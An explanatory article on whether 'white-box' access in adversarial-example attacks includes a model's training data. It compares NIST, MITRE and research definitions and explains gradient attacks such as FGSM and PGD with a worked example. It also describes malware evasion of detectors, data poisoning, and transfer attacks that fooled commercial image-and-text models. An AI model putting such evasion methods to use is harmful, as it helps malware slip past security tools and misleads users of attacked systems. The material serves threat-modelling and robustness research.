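# Does access to training data count as white-box access in attacks with adversarial examples?

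## What can an attacker know about a model?

In a white-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker can see inside the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may see only the model's answers to inputs. The two terms come up most often in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Researchers agree that a white-box attacker knows the model's structure and learned parameters, but they disagree on whether the attacker also has the training data.

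### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, which reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered the photograph by an amount too small to see. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, then labelled it a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

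Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by simple addition. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every input value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, increases the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. A neural network is not a single sum, but they argue that common networks behave linearly enough for much the same thing to happen.

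Current models are vulnerable to adversarial examples too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes another altered image of a panda, which commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe as a dog.

Altered malware has to keep working, but the alteration need not be invisible. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) attacked MalConv, a neural network that takes in the raw bytes of a Windows program and outputs the probability that the program is malicious. They added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious programs, which does not affect what the programs do. They chose the bytes by using the network's weights to calculate how its output would respond to each change. The added bytes made up at most about 1% of the million bytes the network takes in, and they got the malware past the detector in 60% of cases.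 Random bytes in the same place had very little effect. The researchers had trained their copy of MalConv on less data than its designers used, which may have made it easier to evade.

### Where a model comes from

To say what the attacker in such a case knew, it helps to have a list of what there is to know. A convenient way to get one is to write down how a model comes into being. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, put it as a function:

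h ← train(H, X, Y, r)

H is the architecture, meaning the model's layers and how they connect, without learned weights. X is the set of training inputs and Y the set of their correct labels; together they are the training data. The developers drew this data from a wider source, the data distribution, such as all the photographs or Windows programs they might have collected. The letter r stands for the random choices in training. The output, h, is the trained model, which is the architecture with its learned weights.

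The weights that training produces also depend on the randomness, r. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network five times on the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seeds. The seeds determined the starting weights, the grouping of images into batches, and which parts of the network to switch off at each step (a technique called dropout). Four of the runs ended with an error rate of 0.77% and the fifth with 0.83%. H, X and Y were the same in every run and the accuracy hardly changed, but each run produced different weights. Someone who knows everything on the right-hand side except r can therefore build a model very similar to h without having h itself.

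The training function runs once. After that, a neural network such as GoogLeNet or MalConv classifies new inputs with its architecture and weights, without using the training data X and Y.

### The things an attacker might know

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) lists five kinds of knowledge an attacker can have: the training set or part of it, the features the system uses to represent an input, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and the model's feedback on inputs the attacker chooses. The table divides this knowledge slightly more finely, based on the training function, and applies the division to the malware detector that Kolosnjaji and colleagues built.

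| What the attacker might know | Symbol | For the malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | H | A vector for each byte, two convolutional layers, and a final layer that gives the probability of malware |
| Weights | the learned part of h | The numbers in those layers after training |
| Training algorithm | train | The quantity that training minimizes, and the settings |
| Training data | X, Y | The exact programs in the training set, about 6,600 of them, each with its label of malicious or benign |
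| Other samples from the same distribution | none | Different malware from the same public repositories, and harmless programs from a web search |
| Randomness | r | The starting weights and the order of the training files |
| Defenses | in train, or around h | For example, a check that rejects files with stray bytes at the end |
| Answers to queries | h(x), for an x the attacker picks | The verdict on a file, or the probability behind the verdict |

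Knowledge of a model's features is included under architecture here, though some authors give it a row of its own. An image classifier's features are simply the pixels, so the attacker has nothing to find out. Other systems first reduce the input to a set of measurements. EMBER, a widely used malware classifier, uses measurements such as a file's size, its imported functions and statistics about its text strings. An attacker who does not know this could waste effort on changes that don't affect any of the measurements.

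The rows for training data and for other samples are the easiest to confuse. An attacker who wants to evade a spam filter can collect spam and ordinary mail from another source. This data is of the right kind, and perhaps from the same distribution, but it isn't the mail that the filter learned from. Almost every attacker knows something about the training data. As Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, anyone who knows that a network tells animals apart also knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Only possession of the actual training data, X and Y, is therefore in dispute.

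The amount of information an attacker can get from queries also varies. Some systems return only a label, while others return a score for every possible label, which helps an attacker judge how close an input is to being labeled differently. Outsiders may have no direct way to query a model inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car.

Defenses overlap with the training algorithm. In adversarial training, a common defense, developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to X, so the defense is part of how h was trained. Tramèr and colleagues give even their black-box attackers the training procedure so that the attackers know which defense the developers applied.

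### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

A threat model describes the attacker a defender has in mind. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that a defense without a threat model is not really a scientific claim, because either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could.

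An attacker may accept any wrong answer or want a particular one. Someone attacking a malware detector usually wants malware to be classified as harmless, since they gain little from having a harmless program flagged.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do, which for adversarial examples mostly means how far the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, the test would be pointless, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues write the usual limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them, and ε the perturbation budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value. In the malware attack above, the limit was 10,000 added bytes.

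Knowledge then means whichever items in the table the attacker has. The three parts are independent in principle. For example, an attacker with complete knowledge of a model may be able to change only a few pixels, while one who knows nothing about it may be able to submit any file.

### Reading the training data and altering it

Access to training data can mean reading it or altering it. In a threat model, reading the data falls under the attacker's knowledge, while altering it falls under the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who alters the data is carrying out a poisoning attack, which is different from an attack with adversarial examples.

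A poisoner changes X or Y before training, so that the training function produces a different and worse model instead of h. Someone who crafts an adversarial example leaves h unchanged and alters the input x that it receives after training, which the literature calls evasion. A person who only obtains a copy of the training data has changed neither the model nor the input, and the copy is useful only if it helps them choose a better x′.

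Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used the same modified malware for evasion and poisoning. For evasion, they used automatic tools to modify real malware so that it would still run but would get past the EMBER classifier. This succeeded for 98.35% of the samples in one of their two collections. For poisoning, they added some of the modified malware, falsely labeled "benign", to the training set of a new classifier. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of adversarial malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This increase came from adding files to the training set, so it isn't evidence of what an attacker gains from reading one.

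*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists control of training data among the attacker's capabilities and treats the attacker's knowledge under a separate heading. It adds that access to the data may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify anything. From here on, access to training data means being able to read it, not modify it. Biggio and colleagues make the same restriction in their description of the evasion problem, where the attacker may know the training set but may not modify it.

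### White, gray and black boxes

An attacker may have or lack each of the eight items, which gives 256 combinations, too many to name individually, so people use three broad labels. White-box means full knowledge, black-box means little or no knowledge beyond query answers, and gray-box means anything in between.

Biggio and Roli describe what an attacker knows as a list of four items, which are the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the weights. They put a hat over any item that the attacker has only in approximate form. In their typical gray-box case, the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker collects substitute data from a similar source and trains a substitute model on it, so the training data and the weights are written with hats.

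An attacker can have some of these items without the others. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes an attacker who has the exact training data, because it is public, but does not know the learning algorithm. An attacker can also have the weights without the data, since anyone can download the weights of many current models whose developers have never released the training data. Neither attacker has an obvious place on a single scale from black-box to white-box, because each has something the other lacks.

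The substitute model in the gray-box case is called a surrogate, which the attacker trains or obtains to stand in for the target. Adversarial examples that work on one model often work on others, even those with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker can therefore craft them on a surrogate and use them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using three publicly available image-and-text models, without querying the target models during the process. Given the altered images, GPT-5.4 described the scene they had chosen instead of the real one in 77.2% of cases.

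Transfer is part of the reason the labels need care. If an attacker can do this well from outside, it is not obvious how much each further item of inside knowledge adds, or which items a defender should assume the attacker has. For most rows of the table, people agree on what the white-box label means. An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and the weights, and can therefore compute the answer to any query without querying the model. Published definitions conflict on the training data. If two attackers both have H and the weights, but only one also has the exact training examples and labels, X and Y, the definitions disagree on whether both are white-box attackers or only the one with the data.

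## Do published definitions of white-box access include the training data?

Some published definitions of white-box access include the training data, and others do not. Suppose an attacker has downloaded a model's weights but has never seen its training data. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as an example of a gray-box attack. Under the definition from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues ways of attacking computer systems, the same attacker has white-box access.

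Definitions in research papers and surveys also vary. Of thirteen from 2017 to 2026, including those two, five count the training data as part of white-box access and four leave it out. Each of the other four either includes it only in some cases or requires the attacker to know the data distribution but not the data itself.

### NIST and MITRE

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy to give the field a common language, but its use is voluntary. In its general section on attackers' knowledge, the taxonomy defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers, rather than values the model learns. The list omits the weights, but full knowledge must include them, because the same section classifies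 an attacker without them as gray-box.

NIST's examples of gray-box attackers include someone who knows the model's architecture but not its weights, and someone who knows both but not the training data. The second attacker can craft adversarial examples directly on the target model, but the first needs a surrogate model.

In the section on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues give the white-box attacker "full knowledge of the model architecture and parameters" and do not mention the training data. They refer the reader back to the general section as though the two definitions were the same. An attacker who has the weights but not the data is therefore gray-box in the general section and white-box in the evasion section. The glossary has no entry for any of the three labels.

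MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called Full AI Model Access, created in 2021 and last modified in May 2026. The entry equates full access with white-box access and defines this as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and "class ontology", the set of categories the model can assign. *Full AI Model Access*, a page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defenses, has the same definition.

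The omission of training data seems deliberate, because MITRE lists datasets and models as separate entries among the public materials that an attacker might acquire. According to MITRE, either can help an attacker build a stand-in for the target, but an attacker who obtains part of the actual model in use can craft adversarial inputs on it directly. Someone who copies a model file from a company's server has full access in MITRE's sense, and can craft and check an attack offline, where the company is unlikely to notice.

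If a company's model weights leaked, its security team would report white-box exposure under MITRE's definition and gray-box exposure under NIST's general definition, even though the attacker would have the same access in both cases.

MITRE applies its definition to classifiers, generative models and AI agents, while NIST's three labels are in the part of its taxonomy on predictive AI, such as classifiers. The part on generative AI has sections on the attacker's goals and capabilities but none on the attacker's knowledge.

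### Definitions that include the data

The most inclusive definitions assume that a white-box attacker knows everything. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks on neural networks, assumes that the attacker knows everything related to the trained network, including the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters, the weights and details such as the number of layers. It defines a black-box attacker as one who has no access to the trained model and sees only its output.

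Yuan and colleagues have no gray-box category, so they have no label for an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. This attacker has access to the trained model but lacks the data, which is on their white-box list.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) give a white-box attacker the architecture, the weights and the training data. Every other attacker is black-box and has none of these, which leaves the same gap for attackers who have only some of them. Grosse and colleagues explain that they assume so much knowledge because a defense that withstands the strongest possible attacker offers a stronger guarantee, even if few real attackers know that much. Their defense gives another reason to include the data. It used a statistical test to check whether a batch of inputs differed from the model's training data, so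 an attacker with that data would know what the test treated as normal.

The appendix to the paper by Tramèr and colleagues has the longest list of what a white-box attacker knows. In terms of the training function introduced earlier, h ← train(H, X, Y, r), their formal white-box attacker has the training algorithm, the architecture H, the training data X and Y, the randomness r and the trained model h. This is more than the attacker strictly needs, because someone with everything on the right-hand side, including r, could in principle repeat the training and obtain h exactly. Having h does not by itself provide X and Y.

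None of the other twelve definitions mentions the randomness of training, although several describe the attacker's knowledge as full or complete. These terms are evidently imprecise, so authors have to decide what to include, and training data is one of the items on which they differ.

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also includes the training data in white-box access. Its white-box attacker knows all information about the target model "as well as the dataset to train the target model". This wording treats the dataset as separate from the model. The paper uses gray-box for the wide range of cases between white-box and black-box, so an attacker with only the weights would be gray-box, as in NIST's example.

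### Definitions that stop at the model

Other definitions list only parts of the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* says the white-box attacker has all the information about the target network, "including its architecture, parameters, gradients, etc." A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input value, showing how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. Anyone with the architecture and parameters can calculate it for a labeled input.

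It is unclear whether the "etc." includes the training data. The survey's introduction to its terms mentions the question of whether the attacker knows the training set, but the definition that follows leaves it open. In the survey's later mathematical description of the white-box attacker's task, the attacker receives two things, the classifier and the labeled example to alter.

*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) defines white-box access even more narrowly, as knowledge of the model's parameters and gradient. Listing the gradient adds no access, since an attacker who has the model can compute it, but it indicates that the reviewers think the access is for using the gradient.

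Carlini and colleagues classify access to the training data most clearly. They define white-box access as "complete knowledge of the model and its parameters" and black-box access as no knowledge of the model. They note that the degree of black-box access depends on how many queries the attacker may make, whether the model's answers include probabilities, and whether the attacker has the training data. Under these definitions, an attacker could have all the training data and still have only black-box access.

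In a later passage on what a defender may keep secret, Carlini and colleagues describe a white-box evaluation as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the underlying system. Read alone, that phrase could include the training data, which would be in some tension with the earlier passage.

The two definitions come from overlapping groups of researchers. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Papernot, who co-wrote the guidelines with Carlini, had earlier co-written the 2017 paper with Tramèr in which the white-box attacker receives the training data. Papernot also co-wrote the paper by Grosse and colleagues.

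### Definitions that hedge or ask for less

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's parameter values, architecture and training method, "and in some cases its training data as well". This definition accurately reflects the disagreement in the literature, but a reader who knows only that an attack is white-box still cannot tell whether the attacker had the training data.

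Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) hedge similarly in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey on interpreting models. Their attacker knows everything about the model, which "may include model architecture, weights, hyper-parameters and even training data". The word "even" suggests they regard the data as an extreme case. They label one particular attack white-box "since model gradients are available", without mentioning the training data.

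Two other works require knowledge of the data distribution instead of the training data, which is a much weaker requirement. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) uses a training function very like the one that Tramèr and colleagues use. Its white-box attacker knows the model, the training algorithm, the weights and the distribution, but the paper does not list the training examples or the randomness. One kind of black-box attacker in the paper also knows the distribution and uses it to train a surrogate, so knowledge of the distribution cannot distinguish white-box from black-box access. Knowledge of the weights does, and the paper's table comparing the two kinds of attack mentions only the architecture and the parameters.

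The other is *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks on models that use tables of data, such as bank loan records. It first explains that the three labels reflect an attacker's access to the architecture, the parameters and the training data. In the next paragraph, the white-box attacker has the architecture, the parameters and the distribution of the training data. The contrast is probably unintended, although an attacker can know the distribution without having the training data.

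Another convention in the literature defines white-box attackers as those who have the model's architecture and parameters, with or without the training data, because their attack does not use the data. Gray-box attackers have the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters. Under this convention, attackers are gray-box because they have the training data, whereas the attacker in NIST's example is gray-box because they lack it.

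The table lists the thirteen definitions by year. The last column gives the label, under each definition, for an attacker who has the architecture and the weights but not the training data.

| Year | Source | What the white-box attacker knows | Is the training data included? | Label for an attacker with the weights but not the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Yuan and colleagues | Everything about the trained network | Yes | None fits |
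| 2017 | Grosse and colleagues | Architecture, weights, training data | Yes | None fits |
| 2017 | Tramèr and colleagues, formal definition | Training algorithm, architecture, training data, randomness, weights | Yes | None fits |
| 2018 | Chakraborty and colleagues | Architecture, training algorithm, weights, data distribution | Only the distribution | White-box, given the distribution |
| 2018 | Akhtar and Mian | Weights, architecture, training method | In some cases | White-box in most cases |
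| 2019 | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* | Architecture, weights, gradients, "etc." | Not listed | White-box |
| 2019 | Carlini and colleagues | The model and its weights | No, listed under black-box access | White-box |
| 2020 | Liu and colleagues | Everything about the model | Possibly | White-box, on a loose reading |
| 2021 | Ling and colleagues | All information about the model, and its training dataset | Yes | Gray-box |
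| 2023 | *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* | Weights and gradient | Not listed | White-box |
| 2025 | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST), general definition | The full system | Yes | Gray-box |
| 2025 | He and colleagues | Architecture, weights, data distribution | Only the distribution | White-box, given the distribution |
| 2026 version | MITRE | Architecture, weights, set of categories | Not listed | White-box |

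### An attacker with the data but not the weights

It is also unsettled whether black-box access excludes the training data. Tramèr and colleagues formally define a black-box attacker as one who knows the target's architecture and training algorithm and can draw new samples from the data distribution. In their experiments, however, the black-box attackers trained surrogate models on the target's own training set. They note that this makes the attackers slightly stronger than the definition allows, but they keep the black-box label. Their main requirement is that a black-box attacker never learns the target's weights or the randomness of its training.

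Carlini and colleagues would also class these attackers as black-box. NIST would not, because it defines a black-box attacker as one who may query the model but has no other information about how it was trained. Someone who has the training set has a good deal of that information, and so falls in NIST's gray-box range. Under the convention that defines gray-box access as access to the training data, the same person is clearly a gray-box attacker.

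Gray-box has other meanings too. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, it refers to an attacker who uses full access to a model to train a second network that generates adversarial examples, and who no longer needs the target after that. This definition depends on when the attacker has access to the model and has nothing to do with the training data. Akhtar and Mian note that some authors use "semi-black-box" for any attack that draws on information about the target.

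Whether white-box access includes the training data affects an argument by Carlini and colleagues, that robustness under white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The implication follows if a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows. But under their definitions, a black-box attacker may have the training data when a white-box attacker does not. The implication then depends on assuming that the data gives an attacker nothing useful beyond what the weights provide. This may well be true in most cases, but it does not follow from the definitions.

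### Why usage split

The term "white-box" seems to have two meanings. It can describe a worst case, in which the defender assumes that the attacker knows everything, so that the test result doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. It can also describe a way of working, in which the attacker can look inside the model and calculate gradients. An attacker who knows everything can also calculate gradients, so people who use either meaning agree about most attacks. They disagree only about information that is part of "everything" but isn't used to calculate gradients, and the training data is the main example.

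Computer security researchers have long considered the worst case, and they often described several kinds of attack in one scheme. When Biggio and colleagues presented their evasion attack in 2013, they listed the training set first among the things an attacker might know. But their attacker with perfect knowledge needed only the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. In Biggio and Roli's later scheme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, which means all four items on their list, including the training data.

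Biggio and Roli's scheme covers poisoning as well as evasion, which probably explains the change. To choose the most damaging example to add to a training set, a poisoner has to predict the model that training will produce, which depends on all the other examples in the set. If one list of what the attacker knows covers both kinds of attack, it has to include the training data, so an evasion attacker with full knowledge has the data too. Suciu and colleagues, whom NIST credits with a framework for classifying gray-box attacks, also dealt with evasion and poisoning together.

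The NIST taxonomy supports this explanation. Its general section covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and defines white-box access to include the training data. The definition in its section on evasion leaves the training data out.

The gradient-based idea of white-box access comes from how most attacks on neural networks work. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to 2013, when the teams of Szegedy and Biggio independently found they could create adversarial examples by following gradients. In both cases the attacker could inspect the whole model. Many later attacks refined the same procedure, and deep-learning researchers came to use "white-box" for any attack that needs the target's gradients.

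Outside their appendix, Tramèr and colleagues use the term in this way, calling attackers white-box if they have access to the model's parameters. They had entered one of their models in a competition, and they remark that once they had released it publicly, other entrants could target it with white-box attacks. Those entrants could already obtain the model's training images, which came from the public ImageNet collection, and the release added the weights.

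Several other works are also inconsistent about whether white-box access includes the training data. Yuan and colleagues include it in their formal taxonomy, but their introduction describes the attacker's possible knowledge of a trained model as "architectures and parameters". Chakraborty and colleagues mention the training data distribution in their definition but omit it from their table. Authors tend to give a long list when they define full knowledge, but mention only what an attack uses when they explain how it works.

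Researchers may have overlooked the conflict between these definitions because they usually test on public data. Yuan and colleagues name MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three standard image datasets, and researchers can download all of them. A researcher who attacks a model trained on MNIST has the training data whether or not the attack uses it. A definition that requires access to the data is then no harder to satisfy than one that doesn't, so researchers have little reason to notice which one a paper uses.

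Ling and colleagues report that security companies usually treat their collections of malicious files as private property and rarely release them, and that malware research has no dataset as widely used as the standard image collections. In malware research, then, it is a lot to assume that an attacker has the training data. This may explain why their survey mentions the dataset explicitly and asks researchers who propose gray-box attacks to state how much the attacker knows about it. The type of data does not fully explain why definitions differ, though, since Yuan and colleagues wrote mainly about images and also included the training data in theirs.

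### White-box access in research on privacy

In privacy attacks, the attacker is often trying to discover the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list several such attacks. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the content of training examples. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record, such as one patient's file, and tries to find out whether it was in the training set.

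Researchers who study membership inference also use the term "white-box access", but they cannot mean that the attacker has the training data. An attacker with a copy of the training set could check whether it contains a record by looking the record up, so a white-box membership inference attack is only worth studying if white-box access means access to the model.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe an early model inversion attack by Fredrikson and colleagues. The target was a linear model that predicted the right dose of a drug from a patient's personal details, medical history and genetic markers. An attacker with white-box access to the model wanted to learn one of a patient's genetic markers. Knowing the patient's other details and the dose, the attacker could try every possible value of the marker and keep the one that fitted best. The method became impractical when many details were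 unknown, because there were too many combinations to try.

In later work, Fredrikson and colleagues used access to face-recognition models and a person's name to recover pictures of that person's face. The models had been trained on photographs of the people they recognized. If access had included the training data, the attack would have been unnecessary, because the attacker would already have had the photographs.

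The same reasoning applies to attacks whose target is the model. In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn the architecture or the weights, so an attacker who already has white-box access in any of the thirteen senses has no reason to carry out the attack. In practice, privacy researchers assume that the attacker doesn't start with the information the attack is meant to find.

Including the training data in the definition causes a problem when a taxonomy, NIST's for example, applies one general definition of white-box access to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Read literally, that definition gives a white-box attacker the answer to a membership-inference attack in advance. This is not a reason to exclude the training data for evasion, where the attacker is not trying to discover it. A definition that requires only the architecture and the weights works for both evasion and attacks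 on the privacy of the training data, but it gives a poisoner less access than the worst case would require.

### Recent definitions and an alternative to the labels

The most recent definitions still disagree. In 2025, NIST included the training data in its general definition, while the definition by He and colleagues included only the data's distribution. MITRE revised its catalogue in 2026 and still lists neither. Earlier definitions show no steady trend either. All three from 2017 include the data, both from 2019 leave it out, and the one by Ling and colleagues from 2021 includes it. Thirteen definitions are too few to measure how common each usage is, but they do show that a reader cannot infer what "white-box" means from a paper's date.

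In their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner observed that earlier work had used white-box, gray-box, black-box and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, often giving the same word more than one meaning. They listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of adding another set of definitions. The list includes the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, and any randomness that the defense uses when it runs. For attackers without the architecture and weights, it also includes whether the attacker may query the model and what form the answers take.

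In this list the training data is next to the training algorithm and separate from the weights, so an author has to mention it explicitly. Ling and colleagues ask for a similar statement, but only for gray-box attacks, because they assume white-box is already clear. The definitions vary so much that white-box attacks need one too. For example, "The attacker has the architecture and the weights but not the training data" means the same thing to readers who follow NIST and readers who follow MITRE.

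## Does an attacker who has the weights need the training data?

An attacker who has a model's weights does not normally need its training data to craft an adversarial example. The standard attacks calculate how a slight change to the input would change the model's error, using the model, the input and a label. The argument that the data adds nothing depends on some conditions, and anyone who makes it must also explain why attacks crafted on a surrogate model sometimes work better than attacks that use the target's own weights.

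### How a gradient attack works

Training a neural network and attacking one both rely on a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on an input x with correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls.

In training, developers adjust θ to lower the average loss over the training examples. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss on one example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two in a formula for training a model that withstands attacks:

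minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attacker chooses δ, the change to the input, within the perturbation budget. The attack is the part in the outer parentheses, where θ, x and y are already fixed. The average over the data is outside those parentheses, in the defender's part of the problem.

To raise the loss, the attacker has to know which way to change each input value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, written ∇ₓL, gives this direction. Its entry for each value is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and negative if it would lower the loss. The attacker needs this gradient for a single example, whereas developers training a model calculate gradients with respect to the weights and average them over many training examples.

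The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each positive number into 1 and each negative number into −1, so every input value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the method caused a simple classifier of handwritten digits to misclassify 99.9% of test images, which it had not trained on.

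A single step works best when the loss rises in nearly a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes better with curves, because the attacker takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Attackers often run the process from several random points within the limit and keep the best result.

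The extra steps can make an attack considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network classified 56.1% of the images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) doesn't include the training data in its list of everything an attacker has to supply to run PGD. The list consists of the original input and its label, the target model, the loss function, the projection, the number of steps and the step size.

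### A worked example

A spam classifier might compute a score by multiplying three features by the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and adding the results, with no bias (a constant added to the score). It answers "spam" if the score is positive and "not spam" if it is negative. The features can take any value. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the classifier answers "spam".

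The attacker wants a negative score and may move each feature by up to ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from the features with positive weights and adds ε to the one with a negative weight. This gives (0.5 − ε, 0.4 + ε, 0.2 − ε), which scores 0.7 − 2ε − ε − 0.5ε = 0.7 − 3.5ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.20. With ε = 0.21, the altered input is (0.29, 0.61, −0.01) and the score is −0.035.

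The fast gradient sign method produces the same change. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient at the original input is about (−0.66, 0.33, −0.17), which is −0.33 times the weights. Its signs are minus, plus and minus, so the attacker lowers the first and third features and raises the second.

No other change within the budget lowers the score further, because every feature already moves as far as it may in the most damaging direction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, the type of model in this example. Anyone with the weights can therefore flip the label at ε = 0.21, but nobody can at ε = 0.19, however much they know about the training data.

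Many different training sets could have produced the same weights. For instance, if the developers had listed every training example twice, the average loss would have been the same for any choice of weights, so the best weights would have been the same. The attack is the same for all of these training sets, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the developers used.

### Why the weights are enough

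The same reasoning applies to models of any size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: the classifier gives it the wrong label, it is within ε of the original, and it is a valid input. Only the first condition refers to the classifier, and none refers to the training data. In the training function h ← train(H, X, Y, r), the data X and Y affect which inputs fool the model only through h. If two companies trained on different data and ended up with the same h, the same inputs would fool both models.

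An attacker who has h therefore has all the information there is about which inputs fool it. In principle, they could find an adversarial example by testing every permitted input, but there are far too many. If each of the 150,000 values in a colour image can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 70,000 digits. Attackers follow gradients because they can't search all of these. They lack computing power or a better way to search, not information about the model.

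This argument assumes that the attacker can see the whole deployed function, which may include more than the network. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defense to give attacks access to the entire defense. If a system compares each input with stored training examples before answering, an attacker who has the weights but not those examples has only part of the function.

Some defenses also make new random choices each time they run, for example by randomly altering the input before classifying it. The attacker can't know these choices in advance but can average the gradient over many of them. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they attacked randomized defenses. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random choices, which is part of the deployed function, but doesn't need the training data.

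The argument also assumes that the attacker is changing one input at a time and already has that input and its label. This is usually true in evasion. For example, someone who wants to get a malicious program past a detector has the program and knows it is malicious. The assumption is less clearly true for someone who wants a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on many inputs, because they need sample inputs to design it.

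However, the attacker can get the label from the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues use a version of the single-step attack in which the attacker finds the label the model rates least likely for the input, then moves the input towards that label, the only one the attack uses.

Finally, the attacker's search must find an adversarial example if one exists. Gradient methods don't guarantee this, because they can stop at a point where every small change lowers the loss even though a higher loss is possible elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that an attacker using only gradients could get close to the highest possible loss on the networks they tested, though it doesn't rule out a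 much higher loss at a point PGD can't reach.

### Knowing the training process instead

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, compare a white-box attacker with a "translucent-box" attacker. Both know the architecture and the defense. The white-box attacker also knows all the parameters, whereas the translucent-box attacker knows only the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data. The translucent-box attacker therefore has to train surrogate models by the same process and rely on adversarial examples transferring from them to the target.

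Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box attacker may know less in some respects, and may not even know the distribution of the training data. But they say that knowing every detail of the model is "strictly more powerful" for crafting adversarial examples than knowing the training process.

They state this without proof, but it follows from the general argument when the conditions above are met. The white-box attacker can search h directly, and so could in principle find any example that works for the translucent-box attacker. The white-box attacker can also check that an example works before using it, whereas the translucent-box attacker can test it only on surrogates. The same reasoning fills the gap in Carlini and colleagues' claim that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness.

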